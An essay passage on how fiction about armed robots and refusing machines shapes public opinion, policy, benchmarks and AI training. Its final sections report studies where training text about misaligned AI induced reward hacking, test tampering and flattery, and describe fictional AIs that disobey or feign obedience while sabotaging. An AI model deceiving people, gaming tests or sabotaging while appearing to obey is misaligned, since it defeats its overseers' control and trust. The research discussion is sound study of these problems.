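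Another way out is to reject Sparrow's claim about punishment. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, in The Gradient, defends punishing the machine itself. One possible reason is deterrence, since a machine that changes its plans when it expects a penalty might behave better under threat of one, whether or not it can suffer. But deterrence would only make the next attack less likely. It would be little comfort to the families of the surrendering soldiers, who want somebody to understand what he has done.

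In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) later put more weight on the attitude that such weapons express. He argues that they fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers, or even convey contempt. A reply, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), objects that the weapons armies already accept are no different. An artillery shell conveys no respect for the people it kills. A sentient weapon might do slightly better, since it could consider whether a person ought to die.

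## What the stories have changed outside fiction

Sparrow's aircraft is hypothetical, and most people have met thinking weapons only in films. Even so, there is little evidence that those films influence what people think of real weapons. Nearly all the evidence concerns robot fiction in general, above all the *Terminator* films, in which a newly self-aware American defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robot assassins after the survivors. Very little of it is specifically about stories in which the weapon refuses.

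### A survey of science-fiction viewers

People who want a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to frighten the public. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects people's opinions of these weapons. Their survey experiment, which they summarise on the website Good Authority, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their opinions of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they had science fiction on their minds when they gave their opinions, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer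 robots" made people more hostile to them.

Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the most devoted viewers opposed them more strongly if they had answered the film questions first. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

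Carpenter had tested the label in an earlier YouGov survey of 1,000 US citizens. Support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a neutral description. She concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots themselves are frightening, though she accepts that the phrase affects press coverage.

A sample of this size can miss small effects. With about 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, chance alone could make the halves differ by six percentage points. The result for devoted viewers depends on far fewer people. If they were a tenth of the sample, each half would include about fifty of them, and chance could produce a gap of nearly twenty points.

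Young and Carpenter could randomize the order of the questions but not which films people had watched, so the films may have made devoted viewers suspicious of armed machines, or suspicious people may enjoy such films. Being reminded of a film is also a much weaker exposure than watching one. If decades of robot films had already made nearly all Americans more wary, a reminder would add very little, and the survey would find no effect even though the films had had a large one. To detect that effect, the researchers would have needed a group of Americans who had grown up without robot films.

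We also don't know how far the results apply elsewhere. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) points out that experiments on such weapons have focused almost entirely on Americans and have often described the targets as "terrorists", which may raise approval. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) compared France, India, Japan and the United States because earlier research had not established whether stories about such weapons resonate the same way across countries.

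Fiction can change political attitudes in experiments. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments, none about robots, in which dystopian stories made people readier to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not reduce people's trust in politics. A study closer to the subject, PRIO's *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?*, looked at military games such as *Call of Duty*, which increasingly feature weapons that choose their own targets, and found limits to the games' influence.

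Counting the science-fiction films people have seen doesn't distinguish someone who grew up on *The Terminator* from someone who grew up on *The Iron Giant*. A better test would show one group a film in which an armed robot refuses to kill, a second group a version in which it obeys, and a third group something unrelated, then ask all of them about military drones. It isn't obvious how the first group would answer. Some viewers might worry less because they think a sufficiently clever weapon will develop a conscience, while others might decide that no army should buy a weapon that can change its mind.

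### Film robots in the treaty debate

In 2014, delegates from 87 countries met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons and heard from seventeen lawyers, roboticists and ethicists. Carpenter's article on the talks, *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), opens with a photograph of science-fiction imagery at the meeting. Campaigners had reason to welcome the attention films brought. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published a post that year titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

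Opponents of a ban used the same films to make the campaign look naive. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (Duck of Minerva, 2013), Carpenter answers a writer who blamed American science fiction for teaching people that independent machines will be humanity's downfall. She replies that American films also contain plenty of benign armed robots, which nobody seems to think about when worrying about autonomous weapons. Her correction is fair, and the Giant would be a good example, but it doesn't show which robots people remember, and the frightening ones may be more memorable.

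The films also confuse people about the subject of the debate. Diplomats mainly discuss operational autonomy, whereas Skynet governs itself, or at least has formed its own view of whether humanity should survive. People who picture Skynet when they read about a treaty may conclude that there is no hurry because nobody knows how to build one, and overlook simpler weapons that can already choose whom to hit.

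Carpenter then studied the campaign from the inside. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events. This is a better way than a survey to find out how people in a negotiation use film references, and whether they find them helpful or embarrassing. It can't establish what would have happened without the films, because everyone in the debate comes from a world where they were made. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, has wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator*.

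Officials who wanted to develop military AI also mentioned the films. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, asking how America would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. Work's argument would be just as strong if he had said "fully autonomous weapons", so he probably took only a vivid word from the film. Much of the evidence that science fiction shapes military policy similarly shows officials borrowing names and images, which is easy to document, but doesn't show whether they would have acted differently without them.

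### Reagan and *WarGames*

The evidence for the influence of *WarGames* is much better, but it concerns computer security. *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports that Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on the weekend of its release in June 1983. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons, he described the plot to his advisers and a group of congressmen. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

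In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a national security directive on protecting government computers and communications. It gave a leading role to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Members of Congress disliked having a spy agency oversee civilian computers, and in 1987 they passed a law that gave responsibility for them to the National Bureau of Standards.

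The evidence that *WarGames* influenced policy is far stronger than any for the *Terminator* films. After seeing it in June 1983, President Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the military's computers. A directive on computer security, NSDD-145, followed in 1984. The film wasn't the only cause. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, had warned about the weaknesses of shared computers in 1967, and the film's writers had consulted him. Their film brought his concerns to a president who could order an investigation.

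*WarGames* changed policy because the most realistic part of its plot, a teenager dialling into a military computer, alarmed the officials. Their alarm did not depend on believing that a computer could learn the futility of war, and the directive did not address whether a machine should hold the launch codes. Most people remember the film for the machine's change of mind, but that part of the story had no comparable effect.

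### A film in which the robots refuse

In *Robots as Actors in a Film*, Reina, Ioannou and colleagues (2019) describe how they made the short comedy *No War, A Robot Story* at two universities in Sheffield. In the film, robots live as artists, readers and pub regulars until humans ask them to join a war. The actors are Kilobots, tiny robots that move on two vibrating motors and that researchers use to study swarms. They can't speak, so the film gives them speech balloons, and some wear moustaches or glasses to help the audience tell them apart.

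The first half shows the robots living peacefully. They play football, dance, and have lunch at a charging dock, and one reads a book about how honeybees make decisions. When the humans' request arrives, the robots are divided and protests break out. The buzzing of their motors, which earlier stood for laughter, now sets the rhythm of a protest march. In the end they choose peace.

The film-makers wanted to raise public awareness of military robots, and they say the film does not impose a view. That claim is hard to reconcile with the film's title, or with their description of robots saying no to war as an optimistic future. The film is still a clear case of robotics researchers using a story about refusal to talk to the public about their own field. Reina and colleagues do not report measuring what viewers thought before or after seeing it, so their account does not show whether it worked.

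The team also admits that its robots are nothing like the characters. A Kilobot has a light sensor and an infrared receiver, and the team wrote software that turned a simple list of actions into code for each scene. The robots protest only because they are programmed to move in a protesting rhythm, and they would have enlisted if the script had called for it. Audiences would be wrong to leave the cinema expecting real military robots to object, but they would have learned something useful if they left asking who writes the script.

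### Asking a model what Skynet should have done

Robotics researchers have also used science fiction as a source of test questions. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, collected decisions by robots and AIs from 824 works, including films, television, novels and 95 non-fiction books. They didn't read or watch the works for this purpose. A large language model did nearly all of the work from memory:

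1. It listed works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision.
2. For each work, it recalled the moments of decision.
3. It described each situation from the machine's point of view, without the names, and asked what to do.
4. It wrote down what the machine did in the story and invented better and worse alternatives.
5. It wrote rules that would prevent the bad actions and allow the good ones.

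This produced 9,056 questions, 53,384 possible answers and more than 13,000 rules. The researchers combined rules into "constitutions", lists of principles for a model to follow. They had the model remove overlapping or unethical rules and amend others to close loopholes. One rule, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, forbade violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. This exception could excuse harming people, so the model amended it to rule out any self-defence that might hurt a human.

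One of the test questions describes a defence network that has just become self-aware, has concluded that humanity is the greatest threat to stability, and is preparing to launch its missiles. The human judges and the model, which followed one of the generated constitutions, all rejected the launch. They accepted alternatives such as holding fire and asking human experts to check the reasoning. The question departs slightly from *The Terminator* by making the network attack to save the planet, whereas the film's Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself.

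For the main test, three people judged 264 answers to 51 questions from six works. The researchers scored the model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the 189 answers about which all the judges agreed. They also ran an "adversary" version, in which they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. The figures show how often each set of choices matched the human judgements:

| What decided | Normal | Adversary |
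|---|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% | – |
| Random guessing | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini without a constitution | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| One line: do what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| The Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| A 128-rule constitution from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues present it as good news that the model agrees with people far more often than the machines in fiction do. But writers need something to go wrong, so the fictional machines' worse-than-random results reflect the needs of a plot rather than engineering. The gain from adding a constitution is also smaller than it looks. Without one, the researchers asked Gemini whether an answer was desirable, and with one they asked whether it broke the rules, which they admit is an easier question.

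In normal conditions, rules from science fiction had little advantage over a single sentence about humanity. The constitution in the table beat it by half a percentage point, and a shorter one with 32 rules beat it by about three points. The rules helped much more when the researchers inverted the model's values. A rule against leaving a fenced area still works on a model with good and bad swapped, because the model can follow it without judging what is good. But the most resistant constitution is about 300,000 characters long, which is more than most people would want to read and enough to slow a robot down.

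Three judges are very few, and keeping only the answers on which they agreed removes the hard cases. The model had also already learned many of these stories, so it may have recognised them even with the names removed. More seriously, it only had to sort answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Payne's models, which were newer, would very probably have sorted this missile question correctly too, yet nearly all of his simulated crises went nuclear. Sermanet and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to misunderstand its instructions badly. The results show only that a model can recognise a bad decision when somebody lays it out beside better ones, which Colossus could probably have done too.

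They warn that their constitutions are for research and that people should review any such rules before a robot uses them. The project shows that fiction can supply test cases and draft rules, but it doesn't show that fiction has changed how any working robot behaves.

### Stories in the training text

Science fiction may affect a language model more directly than it affects a person. The model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, including stories and arguments about AI. When it later has to act as an AI, it might draw on how AIs behave in that text, where they often deceive people or seize power. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, set out this worry in his 2025 essay *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*. "Misalignment" here means pursuing aims that conflict with what people want from the system.

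Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a narrow version of the idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests that a program is supposed to pass. The team generated two collections of documents, one claiming that Claude often does this and the other claiming that it never does. Neither contained examples of how to cheat. Models trained further on the first collection flattered users more and occasionally tampered with tests. Anthropic's usual later training, which rewards helpful and harmless answers, removed the worst of this behaviour.

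Tice and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Models given extra documents about misaligned AI behaved worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' score on a measure of misalignment from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

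These experiments can show cause and effect because the researchers controlled what each model was trained on. The survey of film viewers mostly couldn't, because people who have seen many robot films may differ from other people in other ways. But the models in *Alignment Pretraining* were small by commercial standards, and the added documents were synthetic texts that the researchers had chosen to repeat or multiply. A few thousand novels and scripts in a very large body of ordinary training text might matter much less. The two studies also leave open how much later training can repair, since one found that it removed the worst behaviour and the other found a lasting difference.

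Anthropic has described a case in which fiction reached a model by accident. According to the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports its safety tests, an early version of the model sometimes mentioned details from made-up scenarios about a misaligned AI. Researchers had written the scenarios for an earlier experiment, and transcripts of it had ended up in the training text. For instance, the model referred to an invented food company as if that company had been involved in its training. This is good evidence that a model can treat a story about an AI as fact about itself, but much weaker evidence that the story changed the model's goals.

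None of these studies isolates stories in which a weapon refuses to fire, and it is hard to guess what a model would learn from such stories. The missile in "Warhead" obeys a genuine recall order, Golem XIV refuses its owners' orders, and Hactar pretends to obey while sabotaging the bomb. People might admire all three, but a developer would probably want a model to copy only the first.
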